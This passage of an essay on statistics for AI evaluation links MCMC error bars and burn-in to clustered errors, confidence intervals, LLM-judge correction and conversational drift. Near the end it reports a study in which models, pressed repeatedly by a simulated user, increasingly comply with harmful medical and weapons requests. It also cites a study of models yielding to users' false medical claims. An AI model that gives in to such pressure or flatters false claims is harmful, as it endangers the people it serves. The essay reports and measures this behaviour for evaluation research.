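Going from 10 to 100 answers per prompt makes sampling cost ten times as much but barely changes the clustered error, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from having only 200 prompts. The naive error, however, falls to 0.3 points, about an eighth of the correct figure for the population. Spreading the original 2,000 answers over 400 prompts is much more useful.

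To calculate the clustered error, the evaluator averages the answers to each prompt, takes the standard deviation of the 200 averages and divides it by √200. This calculation doesn't require knowing r.

### Related prompts

Miller brought clustered standard errors into model evaluation from the social sciences in 2024. That paper rejects a pooled standard error over all repeated answers, but its main examples are tests in which the questions themselves come in groups. Several questions may concern the same passage of text, or one question may appear in several languages. If sᵢ is the score on question i, s̄ the average and n the number of questions, Miller's formula is

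SE²(clustered) = SE²(ordinary) + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different questions in the same group. As in the formula for a chain, the correction consists of covariances. If scores within groups are unrelated, the products roughly cancel. If all scores within a group are identical, the group counts as one observation.

Miller calculated clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models on three tests. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions in 588 groups, the clustered error was 1.34 points, about three times the ordinary error of 0.44. On MGSM, which has 250 groups, each with ten versions of a translated maths problem, the clustered error was 1.62 and the ordinary error 0.86. On RACE-H, another reading test, they were 0.51 and 0.46.

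If all groups in a test were the same size, the design effect formula would give rough correlations of about 0.5 for DROP, 0.3 for MGSM and 0.1 for RACE-H. DROP and RACE-H are both reading tests, yet they differ so much that an evaluator can't safely apply one test's correction to another, even a similar one.

Even a modest correlation within groups can greatly reduce the effective sample size when the groups are large. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), a study of models that yield to users' false medical claims, used 480 items to compare its AI judge with human raters. The items came from only ten medical questions, with 48 variations on each, and the study allowed for this with a design effect. A correlation of 0.1 would make the design effect 5.7 and reduce the 480 items to the equivalent of 84 independent ones.

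### How much repeated runs can buy

In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured within-prompt correlation on a programming test. They gave 16 models 99 recent problems from the website LeetCode, using two versions of the instructions and five runs of each. This produced 15,840 programs, which LeetCode's system marked as accepted or not. They excluded two models with inconsistent settings from the summary figures.

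With the more detailed instructions, the correlation between runs on the same problem ranged from 0.59 to 0.95, with a median of 0.74. The runs were this correlated because, on average, models solved a problem all five times or failed it all five times in 80% of cases. Repeating a run therefore seldom revealed anything new.

Repeated runs can therefore divide the variance of a single-run score by at most 1/r, however many runs are made. For the median model, 1/r was 1.34, so unlimited repetition would narrow the confidence interval by 14%. The largest possible narrowing for any of the 14 models was 23%.

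Zhou and colleagues also found both errors of the naive calculation in real data. GPT-4.1 solved 59.6% of the problems, and pooling its 495 runs gives a 95% interval 8.6 points wide. The interval should be 18.2 points wide for new problems of the same kind and 4.1 points wide for these 99 problems. Across the 14 models, the pooled interval was typically half the correct width for new problems and twice the correct width for the fixed set. In simulations based on three of the models, the pooled 95% interval contained the population rate in 60% to 72% of datasets. Resampling whole problems together with their runs raised this to about 95%.

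Correlation helps when two models answer the same prompts. Both tend to do badly on the hard ones, so part of the error cancels when the evaluator subtracts one score from the other. Under a formula Miller gives, a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' scores halves the variance of the difference if the scores have equal variance. But Zhou and colleagues compared the 16 programming models on identical problems and still could not separate 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs in the ranking at the 95% level.

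Whether to repeat also depends on what a new prompt costs. Zhou and colleagues derive the best number of answers per prompt as

√[(noise variance / Var(x)) × (cost of a prompt / cost of an answer)]

In the 200-prompt example, the first ratio is 0.4/0.6. Four answers per prompt is best if writing and checking a new prompt costs 24 times as much as sampling an answer, and one is best if prompts are free. They still recommend a pilot with two or three runs per problem, because without repeats the evaluator cannot separate noise from differences between problems.

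Their figures come from one benchmark at a temperature of 0.3, which is lower than many evaluators use. A higher temperature would usually add noise and make repetition more useful, as would a test with more problems of middling difficulty. Other studies confirm that r varies widely. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) asked 20 models to choose between two defensible actions in 225 short scenarios, 30 or 50 times each at temperature zero. The median correlation was 0.985. Each model gave between 6,338 and 11,200 usable answers, which were equivalent to between 214 and 296 independent ones.

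Agents can be less consistent. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran agents 64 times on each question of GAIA, a test of research tasks that require tools. They found the lowest correlation, 0.304, for GPT-4o on the 26 hardest questions. Even there the design effect is 1 + 63 × 0.304, or about 20, so 1,664 runs give about as much information as 83 independent ones. The paper's formula for confidence intervals still divides by the total number of runs, as if they were independent, though the paper later warns against pooling them. Also, 26 questions may be too few for the clustered formula to work well. Didenko and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that it needs about 50 groups, since with fewer it tends to understate the error.

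Repetition is more useful for claims about a fixed benchmark. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested three models on 500 software tasks, with two scaffolds and two temperature settings. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times, for 60,000 runs in all. Each combination's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. They calculate that, at the typical level of noise, detecting a two-point improvement takes about 9 full runs per agent, and a one-point improvement takes 36. These numbers apply to the same 500 tasks, so a developer who wants to know whether an agent is better at software work in general also has to allow for the choice of tasks.

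### Shared states, shared beginnings and shared judges

All of these calculations assume that answers to the same prompt are independent of each other. Agent runs can violate this assumption, for example when one run leaves behind a file that the next run reads, or when several runs slow down because they share an overloaded server. The standard error for "these prompts alone" is then wrong too.

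Caching is an extreme case. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, had AI judges mark the same answers three times to see how consistent the judges were. The service that relayed the requests had stored earlier responses, and at first 99.8% of the repeated judgments came back as exact copies, which made the judges look perfectly consistent. Anand noticed only because the logs recorded an identifier for each response. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that caching would undermine their estimates and that they had nothing in place to detect it.

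Evaluators may also deliberately create dependence to save money. Instead of restarting a long agent task for each run, they can generate the first part once and sample many continuations from it. The continuations are independent given that beginning, but the complete runs are correlated because they share it. If an evaluator generates 20 beginnings for a task and 50 continuations of each, and the correlation between runs with the same beginning is 0.5, the 1,000 runs estimate an average about as precisely as 39 independent runs would.

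Results from Bjarnason and colleagues suggest that the correlation could be high, although they did not branch their runs in this way. Two runs of the same task typically diverged within the first 1% of their text, and small early differences often grew into different strategies. In one case, two runs of a model had identical reasoning for 93 tokens. One then searched a single file and the other a whole directory, and only the second solved the task. Continuations that start from the same run after such a choice all share it.

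A shared judge can correlate every score in an evaluation. If the judge is biased toward one model's style, the same error affects all of that model's answers, and adding prompts does not average it away. Anand estimated the size of this effect from 350,000 judgments by nine AI judges, one of them deliberately weak. When a single judge scored answers from 0 to 5, the test could not reliably detect differences between two models smaller than 0.40 to 1.09 points, depending on the benchmark, even with unlimited questions. The problem almost disappeared when the judge chose the better of two answers, although the answer shown first then had an advantage.

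### Whether the objection holds

The objection that samples are correlated mostly doesn't apply to claims about a fixed set of prompts. Separate generations are independent, unlike MCMC draws, and the evaluator mainly has to rule out caching and shared states.

For a claim about prompts in general, the objection about correlated samples holds, and the MCMC user's standard answer of running for longer does not work. The evaluator needs more prompts, or more groups of prompts if they are related. Correlation is easier for the evaluator to identify, though, because an evaluator usually knows which answers share a prompt and which prompts share a passage, while someone with a Markov chain has to work out from noisy output how far the correlation extends. The correction takes a few lines of code, and Chandrahas's library does it by resampling whole groups. It often goes unused because, as Chandrahas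 observes, the dominant practice is still to report a single accuracy figure with no error bar.

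## Error bars without a formula

The variance of an average of correlated samples, (γ₀ + 2γ₁ + 2γ₂ + …)/N, depends on autocovariances that the user doesn't know, so an MCMC estimate has no ready-made error bar. Statisticians answered this objection by estimating the error from the same run that produced the average. Evaluators of AI models often have a formula for the error, but it becomes unreliable in several common situations.

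### Estimating the error from the run

A 95% error bar of 1.96 standard errors relies on a central limit theorem, under which the averages of many long runs form a bell curve around the true value. In 1992 Geyer drew attention to a version that Kipnis and Varadhan had proved in 1986. It applies to any reversible chain that can reach every part of its target, as long as the autocovariances have a finite sum. The user then only has to estimate that sum.

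Estimating every autocovariance from the run and adding them up fails because the estimates are noisy. To estimate the autocovariance between draws k steps apart, the user multiplies their deviations from the average, adds the products and divides by N, the number of draws. At large distances the true autocovariance is practically zero, but its estimate still has a random error proportional to 1/√N, however large k is. A run gives nearly N such terms, so their combined error does not shrink as the run gets longer.

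If the user adds every term, the total is always zero, because deviations from an average sum to zero. For a run of three draws, 1, 2 and 6, the deviations are −2, −1 and 3. The estimated variance is 14/3 and the two autocovariances are −1/3 and −2. Twice the sum of the autocovariances is −14/3, which cancels the variance.

Window estimators multiply each term by a weight that falls to zero at large distances. A narrow window leaves out real correlation, while a wide one includes more of the noise. Geyer thought these estimators probably work best in well-behaved problems, though they take the most effort.

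The method of batch means avoids estimating autocovariances. The user cuts a run of 10,000 draws into, say, 20 batches of 500, averages each batch, and treats the 20 averages as independent observations. Their standard deviation divided by √20 is the standard error, and a 95% interval extends 2.09 standard errors each way instead of 1.96, to allow for having only 20 observations. The batches must be much longer than the correlation lasts, which the user can't be sure of without looking at the autocovariances.

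Geyer's initial sequence estimators use a property of reversible chains to decide where to stop adding autocovariances. A single autocovariance may be negative, but the sums of adjacent pairs, γ₀ + γ₁, γ₂ + γ₃ and so on, are always positive and steadily decrease. With a correlation of −0.5 between successive draws, for instance, the first four autocovariances are 1, −0.5, 0.25 and −0.125 times the variance of a single draw, and the pairs sum to 0.5 and 0.125 times that variance. A negative estimate for a pair must be noise, so the simplest estimator stops just before the first one. A second version also lowers any pair that exceeds an earlier one, and a third smooths the sequence into a convex curve. In the limit of a very long run, none of the three underestimates the variance of the chain's average.

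### How often the intervals were right

Geyer tested the three initial sequence estimators, and batch means with 10, 20 and 30 batches, on an artificial chain whose mean and variance are known. Each value was 0.98 times the previous one plus fresh noise, so 10,000 draws gave about as much information as 100 independent ones. Over 200 runs, the 95% intervals from all six methods contained the true mean too rarely, from 87.5% of the time with 30 batches to 91% with 10 batches.

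With 200 runs, chance alone moves such a figure by about two percentage points, so the experiment is weak evidence about which method is best. But even 91% is too low to be likely by chance. Part of the shortfall comes from short batches. In this chain, neighbouring batches of 333 draws are still correlated, so the method understates the variance by about 15% on average, compared with about 5% for batches of 1,000.

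The objection had some force in practice, because users' intervals missed the true value about twice as often as they should have. Geyer considered the run length typical of real work, at which the average may be good enough but the estimate of its error is still crude.

The error bars were more reliable on a real problem with a known answer. Sheehan and Thomas had used MCMC to infer the genes behind the blood types of 23 related people. For two of these people, the probability of a particular gene combination was known to be exactly 0.5. Geyer reported eight estimates, from four versions of the sampler run for 250,000 steps each, and all eight lay within 1.6 estimated standard errors of 0.5.

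### Error bars with a proof behind them

The sum of the autocovariances can be infinite, in which case the usual error bar has no justification. Hobert and Jones (2001), in *Honest Exploration of Intractable Probability Distributions via Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, explained how to rule this out by proving two facts about a chain. The drift condition says that the chain tends to return to a central region when it is far from it. The minorization condition says that, from anywhere in that region, the next state has a fixed minimum chance of being drawn from one common distribution.

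Together these conditions guarantee that the chain approaches its stationary distribution at a geometric rate, and a central limit theorem follows. They also provide a way to estimate the error. Whenever the chain draws from the common distribution, its later states no longer depend on its earlier ones, so the stretches between these draws are independent and ordinary statistics apply to them.

The drawback is that someone has to study each new chain mathematically. Hobert and Jones worked through a random effects model of styrene exposure, but acknowledged that most practical users did not seek exact answers. In 2008 James Flegal, Murali Haran and Galin Jones complained that users still rarely reported the accuracy of their estimates. They recommended using the estimated standard error to decide when to stop a run.

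### Yes-or-no answers from a model

For independent yes-or-no answers to one prompt, the objection fails. If the behaviour has probability p, the variance of the observed rate over N answers is exactly p(1 − p)/N. The same formula holds for single answers to N independently chosen prompts. The evaluator doesn't know p, however, and the usual interval puts the observed rate p̂ in its place:

p̂ ± 1.96 √[p̂(1 − p̂)/N]

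This normal approximation works badly near 0 and 1. Suppose a model shows some behaviour 5% of the time and an evaluator collects 20 answers. There is a 36% chance that the behaviour never appears, in which case the formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%. The supposed 95% interval contains the true rate only 64% of the time.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argued that evaluators should stop using intervals based on the central limit theorem when they have fewer than a few hundred data points. Many benchmarks are that small because expert questions and agent tasks are expensive to produce. MLE-Bench, for example, has 75 machine-learning competitions. In their simulations, with true success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, 95% intervals based on the theorem contained the true rate 92.5% of the time even with 100 questions.

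They recommend two replacements for the normal interval. The Wilson interval, from 1927, contains every value of p within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, where the standard error is calculated from p instead of p̂. The Bayesian alternative starts with a uniform prior on p and updates it with the data, which gives a posterior with a simple formula. If a model answers 19 of 20 questions correctly, the normal interval runs from 85% to an impossible 105%, while both alternatives run from 76% to 99%.

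In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) compared more methods on artificial data and on small random subsets of real benchmark results. One was the bootstrap, which recomputes the average on many random resamples of the observed scores. The table shows how often nominal 95% intervals contained the true value.

| Method | Data | 15 items | 30 items | 50 items | 100 items |
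|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Artificial | 69.1% | 80.3% | 87.5% | 91.3% |
| Bootstrap | Artificial | 69.4% | 79.7% | 87.8% | 91.4% |
| Wilson | Artificial | 95.6% | 95.9% | 95.2% | 94.6% |
| Normal | Real | 84.9% | 90.7% | 92.9% | 94.9% |
| Bootstrap | Real | 85.5% | 90.9% | 93.6% | 95.3% |
| Wilson | Real | 96.1% | 95.6% | 95.8% | 96.2% |

The normal interval did worse on the artificial data, which included many rates close to 0 or 1. The bootstrap has the same weakness, because if all the observed scores are 1, so are all the resampled ones.

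Bowyer and colleagues accept that the normal approximation is usually adequate when its assumptions hold, but argue that the alternatives are as easy to use and no worse on large benchmarks. The real-data results suggest that 100 items may be enough for middling success rates. For rare behaviours, even a few hundred may be too few. If the true rate is 1%, a normal interval based on 300 answers contains it only about 80% of the time.

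### Groups, repeated attempts and ratios

Clustered standard errors do not solve the small-sample problem. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated questions in groups, Miller's clustered intervals also had too little coverage when data were scarce. Only a Bayesian method that modelled the differences between groups had the right coverage at every sample size. The comparison favoured this method because the simulated data came from the same model and prior that it assumed. In other tests, where the prior did not match the data, the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than those based on the normal approximation.

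Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, also model the structure of the data, estimating how difficult each question is and how much of the variation comes from different sources. But according to Arawjo, they warn that very small benchmarks limit the usefulness of any frequentist method, meaning one without a prior.

Some scores have no simple variance formula. Pass@k, a common score in programming and mathematics, is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) note in *Don't Pass@k* that evaluators have to approximate its uncertainty, for instance by bootstrapping. They propose replacing Pass@k with a Bayesian estimate of the average success rate, which has exact formulas for the estimate and its standard deviation. On two mathematics contests, their method needed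 about 44 and 27 attempts per question to settle on the ranking of 11 models that it gave after 80 attempts, while Pass@k needed about 70 and 49. This test favours their method, because the reference ranking was based on average success, which is not what Pass@k measures.

Hariri and colleagues' formulas can overestimate how often rare behaviours occur. They place a separate uniform prior on every question, so c successes in N attempts give an estimate of (c + 1)/(N + 2). If a model fails all four attempts at each of 30 questions, its estimated success rate is 1/6, or 17%, with a standard deviation of only 2.6 percentage points. A single uniform prior on the overall rate would give 1/122, or 0.8%. The separate priors do not affect rankings when every model gets the same number of attempts, and Hariri and colleagues show how to convert the uncertainty in their estimate into an uncertainty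 for the plain average. The converted uncertainty still covers only variation between repeated attempts at the same questions.

F1 combines precision, the share of flagged cases that are really positive, with recall, the share of positive cases that the model flags. Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals for F1 are too narrow on small samples, while Bayesian intervals have about the right coverage.

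Wide intervals can have high coverage and still be of little use. In *AMLworld-Compact*, Nitarach, Ngampornsukswadi and colleagues (2026) built a small test of money-laundering detection from more than a million transactions. They kept every illicit transaction, sampled the legitimate ones and weighted the results to represent the full set. In trials with conventional classifiers, the typical error in F1 was at most 2.6 points. The 95% intervals contained the true F1 in at least 99.6% of draws, but were 27 to 55 points wide on average.

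### Comparing two models

If two models answer the same questions, the error in the difference between their scores depends on how often they disagree. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, studied models compressed to take up less memory, which their makers often describe as equivalent to the originals. In one example, two compressed versions of a model scored 0.58 points apart on 1,000 mathematics problems. On 9.1% of the problems the first version was right and the second was wrong, and on 8.5% the reverse was true, so most of these differences cancelled out in the scores.

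Failing to find a difference does not establish equivalence, because a small test may be unable to detect one. Singh therefore asks developers to declare a margin m in advance and show that the difference lies within it. If the models disagree on a share d of the questions and are in truth equally good, Singh's formula requires about

6.18 × d / m²

questions. Singh describes this as enough for an 80% chance of passing, but the chance is really about 60%, because the formula allows for a miss on only one side of the margin. An 80% chance takes a constant of about 8.56 instead of 6.18. In the example, d is 17.66%, so a margin of 2 points requires 2,730 questions by the original formula and about 3,780 by the corrected one. The test had 1,000. Treating the two sets of answers as unrelated would usually demand far more. By the original formula, the typical requirement across 1,707 comparisons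 from public records was 1,855 questions with pairing and 7,722 without. Singh also audited 16 published equivalence claims and found that none had declared a numerical margin.

Researchers disagree about which interval to use for small paired tests. Bowyer and colleagues found that all the non-Bayesian methods they tried did badly, and recommended a Bayesian one that models the correlation between the two models' answers. Arawjo prefers an interval by Bonett and Price, which adds one to each of the two counts of disagreements before applying the normal formula. Its coverage was at least 90% in every setting, while the Bayesian method got worse beyond about 125 questions.

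Arawjo also strongly advises against bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 items. Chandrahas's evalci library uses bootstrap intervals for paired differences, and in its validation they had the expected coverage across 200 simulated trials. But on paired yes-or-no data, none of the bootstrap variants that Arawjo tested reached 95% coverage, even with 100 items, though the bootstrap can work for some kinds of data.

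Reliable intervals may be too wide to show which prompts are worse. In another test, Arawjo compared eight prompts, or 28 pairs, on random sets of 20 support tickets. Even after a correction for the number of comparisons, at least one bootstrap interval missed the true difference in about 90% of the sets. With Bonett–Price intervals, this happened in 0.6% of the sets, but they ruled out the worst prompt in only 3%. With 80 tickets per set, they ruled it out in 97%.

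Large benchmarks can also leave close rankings unsettled. Chandrahas reanalysed nine models' published scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test with 14,042 questions. After correction for all 36 pairwise comparisons, three of the eight gaps between adjacent models were not statistically significant. The answers to individual questions were not public, so Chandrahas could not use a paired analysis, which might have found more of the gaps significant.

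### Judges that make mistakes

All these intervals take the scores as correct, but a language model that marks answers makes errors of its own. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, describes a judge by its sensitivity, the chance that it recognises a true case, and its specificity, the chance that it correctly rejects a false one. If the true rate is θ, the judge reports on average

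θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

If a behaviour occurs in 10% of answers, and the judge correctly labels 90% of the answers that show it and 90% of those that don't, the measured rate will be about 18%. In every 100 answers, the judge will flag about 9 of the 10 true cases and 9 of the 90 others. With 10,000 answers, the normal 95% interval is about 17.2% to 18.8%, which excludes the true rate, and sampling more answers only narrows the interval around 18%.

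An evaluator who has human labels for some answers can correct this. The Rogan–Gladen estimator, from epidemiology, solves the equation for θ:

θ = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here it gives 0.08/0.8, or 10%. The human labels then become the main source of error. If the evaluator estimated the specificity from 100 answers that people had labelled negative, its standard error is 3 points, which contributes 3.4 points to the error in θ. The 10,000 judged answers contribute only 0.5 points. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) provides confidence intervals for the corrected estimate and a procedure for choosing which types of response to label.

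The correction becomes unstable when the judge is poor, because the denominator approaches zero. Prediction-powered inference is more stable. It takes the average human score on a random subset and adds the judge's average on the full set minus its average on that subset, so the judge's bias cancels. In the simulations of *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), intervals from uncorrected scores contained the true value far less often than they should, while those from all the corrected methods contained it close to 95% of the time. But with a judge that was right 60% of the time, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from an improved version of prediction-powered inference.

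A mediocre judge adds less information than one might expect from the number of answers it judges. Arawjo gives a formula by which 1,000 judged answers with 50 human labels provide about as much information as 81 human labels, if the squared correlation between the judge's ratings and people's is 0.4.

The correction is needed even when a judge agrees closely with people. When Arawjo ran standard tests on uncorrected scores from 1 to 5, false findings were most common at agreement levels of 0.80 to 0.90, which researchers usually call almost perfect. A judge can agree with people overall and still favour one side of a comparison. In one constructed example, scores from a judge that favoured length showed no difference between a wordy writing assistant and a plainer version. The corrected estimate put the plainer version 1.43 points ahead, close to the true difference of 1.5.

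The correction can go wrong if the evaluator measures the judge's errors on one model and applies them to another. Fiedler tested this on biology questions. One judge's sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.09 for answers from Gemma 3 and 1.38 for Qwen 2.5 (a sum of 1 is no better than guessing). Sharing one set of error rates across models produced a confidently negative estimate of a difference that was really positive. Evaluators therefore need some human labels for each model before they can justify sharing error rates, which reduces the savings from using a judge.

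## Burn-in and the influence of the starting point

The error bars of an MCMC run measure random variation, but the average can also be wrong because the chain started in an unrepresentative place. To reduce this error, users usually discard the first part of the run as burn-in. They have disagreed for decades about how much to discard, and some discard nothing. Most model evaluations do not need burn-in because each answer starts from scratch. The starting point does matter in long conversations and agent runs, but the early behaviour is usually part of what the evaluator wants to measure.

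### Why early draws are biased

In Geyer's chain, each value is 0.99 times the previous one plus fresh noise. The target and the noise both have mean zero, so if the chain starts at x₀, the expected value of the draw t steps later is 0.99ᵗ × x₀. Geyer shows a run that starts 10 standard deviations from the mean. On average, such a run is still 3.7 standard deviations from the mean after 100 steps and 1.3 after 200.

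The bias of the final average is the sum of these expected values divided by the number of draws, N. The series 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … adds up to 100, so in standard deviations

bias ≈ 10 × 100 / N = 1,000 / N

A run of 10,000 draws therefore has a bias of 0.1 standard deviations, compared with a standard error of 0.14. In a run of a million, the bias is 0.001 and the standard error 0.014. Making the run a hundred times longer divides the bias by 100 but the standard error only by 10, so in a long enough run the starting point hardly matters.

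Burn-in helps in the shorter run. The table shows the effect of discarding different amounts from the run of 10,000. The combined error is the square root of the squared bias plus the squared standard error.

| Draws discarded | Bias | Standard error | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.100 | 0.140 | 0.172 |
| 100 (1%) | 0.037 | 0.141 | 0.146 |
| 200 (2%) | 0.014 | 0.142 | 0.142 |
| 500 (5%) | 0.001 | 0.144 | 0.144 |
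| 5,000 (50%) | 0.000 | 0.198 | 0.198 |

Discarding 200 draws removes most of the bias and costs almost no precision. Discarding half the run gives a larger error than discarding nothing.

### How much to discard

The Los Alamos team dropped 16 steps and kept 48 to 64, so it discarded between a fifth and a quarter of each run. In 1992 Geyer thought that discarding 1% or 2% of a run would usually be enough. He reasoned that a user need not discard many more draws than it takes for the autocovariances to become negligible, and that a run has to be many times longer than that to give a precise answer. He advised discarding more if the autocovariances or a plot of the run showed slow mixing.

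At the 1996 roundtable that Kass and colleagues published, Radford Neal proposed a similar rule. He would discard at least as many initial draws as the longest distance between draws at which any monitored quantity was still substantially correlated. This would typically be a small fraction of the run, and if it was more than half, the run was too short.

Gelman and Rubin's 1992 method discarded the first half of every chain. In *Convergence diagnostics for Markov chain Monte Carlo*, Roy (2019) advises against this because it wastes too many samples. But Margossian and Gelman (2023), in *For how many iterations should we run Markov chain Monte Carlo?*, still recommend an even split as a starting point. One reason is that modern samplers adjust their settings during the early steps, for example how far to move at each step. A sampler that keeps adjusting its settings can end up with the wrong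 stationary distribution, so the program fixes them before it collects any draws. The other reason is that users can estimate the variance of their average from the draws, but have no good way to estimate its bias. Discarding half of a long run raises the standard error by about 41%, but gives some protection against that bias.

A small number of retained draws is often enough for a useful estimate. Margossian and Gelman fitted a model of an influenza outbreak at a British boarding school, using four chains with 1,000 warm-up steps each. With 4,000 retained draws, the estimated median recovery time was 1.85 days. With only 40 retained draws, five repetitions gave estimates between 1.79 and 1.86 days, which would be just as useful to a doctor.

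By 2011, Geyer had concluded that burn-in was unnecessary, though "mostly harmless". If a chain starts near the centre of its target distribution, no early samples need to be discarded. Any point that the user would accept in the sample is a good place to start, such as a peak of the distribution or the point where a previous run ended. Geyer also rejected the argument that burn-in makes the estimate unbiased. Burn-in only makes the bias small, as a good starting point does, and the remaining bias shrinks faster than the standard error as the run gets longer.

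The two positions differ less in practice than they seem to, because someone who starts the final run where a preliminary run ended, and reports only the final run, has in effect discarded the preliminary run as burn-in.

Geyer's argument about long runs also fails when many short runs replace one long run. If 1,000 copies of the 0.99 chain all start 10 standard deviations from the mean and run for 100 steps, their average will be about 6.3 standard deviations from the mean, and adding more copies will not bring it closer. Margossian and Gelman discuss this case because graphics processors can now run thousands of chains at once. Each chain still needs its own warm-up, even if it contributes only one draw.

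Roy describes a rigorous rule proposed by Hobert and Jones, which is to discard draws until the chain's distribution is provably within 0.01 of the target, meaning that no event's probability differs by more than one percentage point. The two-state chain described earlier, which starts at A and should be at B 75% of the time, meets this standard after four steps, when its chance of being at B is 74.1%. Few users can apply the rule, because for a realistic chain someone has to prove how fast it converges.

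### Choosing the cut from the same run

Most users look at the output and discard the early samples, before the chain seems to have settled. Cowles, Roberts and Rosenthal (1997), in *Possible biases induced by MCMC convergence diagnostics*, showed that this can bias the estimates even if the chain starts from its target distribution.

In one experiment, researchers ran 300 chains of 1,000 draws, each starting with an exact draw from the posterior, so no burn-in needed to be discarded. They then applied Geweke's check, which compares the average at the beginning of a run with the average of its second half, and removed the beginning whenever the two differed significantly. Depending on the version of the check, this shortened 41 to 49 of the chains. In those chains, the mean squared error of one estimated parameter was 33% to 125% larger than in the full runs. For a second model, whose chains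 mixed slowly, the error was two to four times as large as in the full runs.

The extra error arises because chance variations in a full run partly cancel. If the beginning happens to be too high and the end slightly too low, the overall average may be about right. A user who notices the difference and removes the beginning gets an average that is too low. The errors in this experiment went in both directions, so the estimates were noisier but had no clear overall bias.

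Other rules do produce a consistent bias. Cowles and colleagues proved that waiting until two independent results closely agree tends to square the probabilities. Suppose two independent runs are each at A 25% of the time and at B 75% of the time, and the user waits until both are in the same state and records it. Both are at B 56.25% of the time and both are at A 6.25% of the time, so the user records B 90% of the time.

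Fixing the percentage in advance avoids this problem, but no percentage suits every chain. Cowles and colleagues calculated the best percentage to discard from a two-state chain that ran for 1,000 steps. When the chain left its starting state with probability 0.01 per step and returned with probability 0.001, the best choice was to discard 20%, which reduced the mean squared error from 0.0257 to 0.0186. Lowering the return probability to 0.0001 raised the best percentage to 45%. When the probabilities of leaving and returning were 0.1 and 0.001, the best percentage was close to zero, and when they were 0.001 and 0.0001, it was almost 100%.

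Their remedy is to use one or more pilot runs to choose how much to discard, then apply that cut to a fresh run and compute the estimate from the fresh run alone. The fresh run has to start in the same way as the pilots but use different random numbers. This takes more computing, but it separates the decision about what to discard from the data that remain.

### When the start matters in model evaluation

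Separate generations from a fixed prompt need no burn-in. The first answer has the same distribution as the thousandth, so discarding the first hundred would only make the estimate less precise.

The starting point matters when something carries over from one output to the next. A model's tenth reply in a conversation depends on the previous nine, and an agent with memory may read notes it wrote last week. In simulated groups, models respond to each other. Some automated searches for harmful behaviour use the response to one test prompt to write the next. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, point out that such searches aim to maximise success and generally stop once they achieve it. The success rate during a search therefore depends on the opening prompt and the stopping rule. Discarding the early attempts would not make it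 an estimate of how often ordinary users see the behaviour.

A conversation is a Markov chain if its state is the whole transcript so far. But the transcript keeps growing, at least until old text no longer fits into the model's input, so the chain never returns to a state it has left and has no stationary distribution. The theorems that guarantee that the influence of an MCMC run's starting point fades therefore do not apply, and only experiments can show whether a model's behaviour stabilises.

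### Drift in long conversations

Salmani and Lewis tested three open-weight models on two harmful requests, one for specialised medical advice and one about building weapons. A second copy of the same model played a user who kept pressing for an answer, and a separate safety classifier labelled every reply. Message numbers include both sides, so message 11 is the model's sixth reply and message 101 is its fifty-first. The share of safe replies was 85% to 100% at first, 38% to 61% at message 11 and 15% to 44% at message 101. Gemma 4 26B's share on the medical request fell from 85% to 38% and then to 15%.

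The first-turn figures are imprecise. Each came from two replies in each of ten conversation trees, so 85% means 17 safe replies out of 20, with a Wilson interval of 64% to 95%. This imprecision can't explain the later decline, which is too large. It is less clear how much of the decline comes from the conversation's length and how much from the user's persistence, because the experiment didn't include a user who did not press. Salmani and Lewis note that the classifier rated more of the simulated user's messages as safe in later turns, while the model's replies kept getting worse. They take this to suggest that earlier concessions influence later replies, but acknowledge that a harmless-looking follow-up can still pursue a harmful aim.

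In more cooperative conversations, drift may level off. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, had models play customers of a shop or an airline, and measured how far their next-token probabilities were from those of GPT-4.1, which had the same goal and history. They modelled the change in this distance D from one turn to the next as

change in D = a + bD + noise

If b lies between −1 and 0, D tends to move towards an equilibrium of −a/b. This is the same kind of process as Geyer's chain, with 1 + b in place of 0.99 and −a/b in place of zero. For Llama 3.1 8B, the estimated equilibrium was 20.4, and reminding the model of its goal at two points lowered it to 17.6.

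This is the closest parallel to a stationary distribution in these studies, but the evidence for it is limited. The conversations lasted only about ten turns, and a line fitted to a short series tends to have a negative slope even when nothing pulls the values back. Salmani and Lewis's models were still getting worse long after ten turns, though under much more hostile conditions.

The subject of the conversation also matters. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked the internal activity of three open-weight models along a direction associated with their usual assistant persona. The models drifted away from it most often in conversations about philosophy and therapy, and generally stayed close to it in those about coding. In writing tasks, they sometimes moved back towards it. An evaluator therefore could not choose a single number of turns after which every conversation has settled.

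Conversations between models can settle into characteristic styles. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. When two copies of a model debated each other, their final replies fell into a region typical of that model, and for a selection of models, repeated runs ended in similar regions. But they subtracted each topic's average before comparing the replies, so their result concerns style and does not show that the starting point had stopped affecting the conversation. When different models debated, they influenced each other unequally. Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly affected its partners, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced, so a long-run average for either would also depend on its partner.

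### Agents that inherit a history

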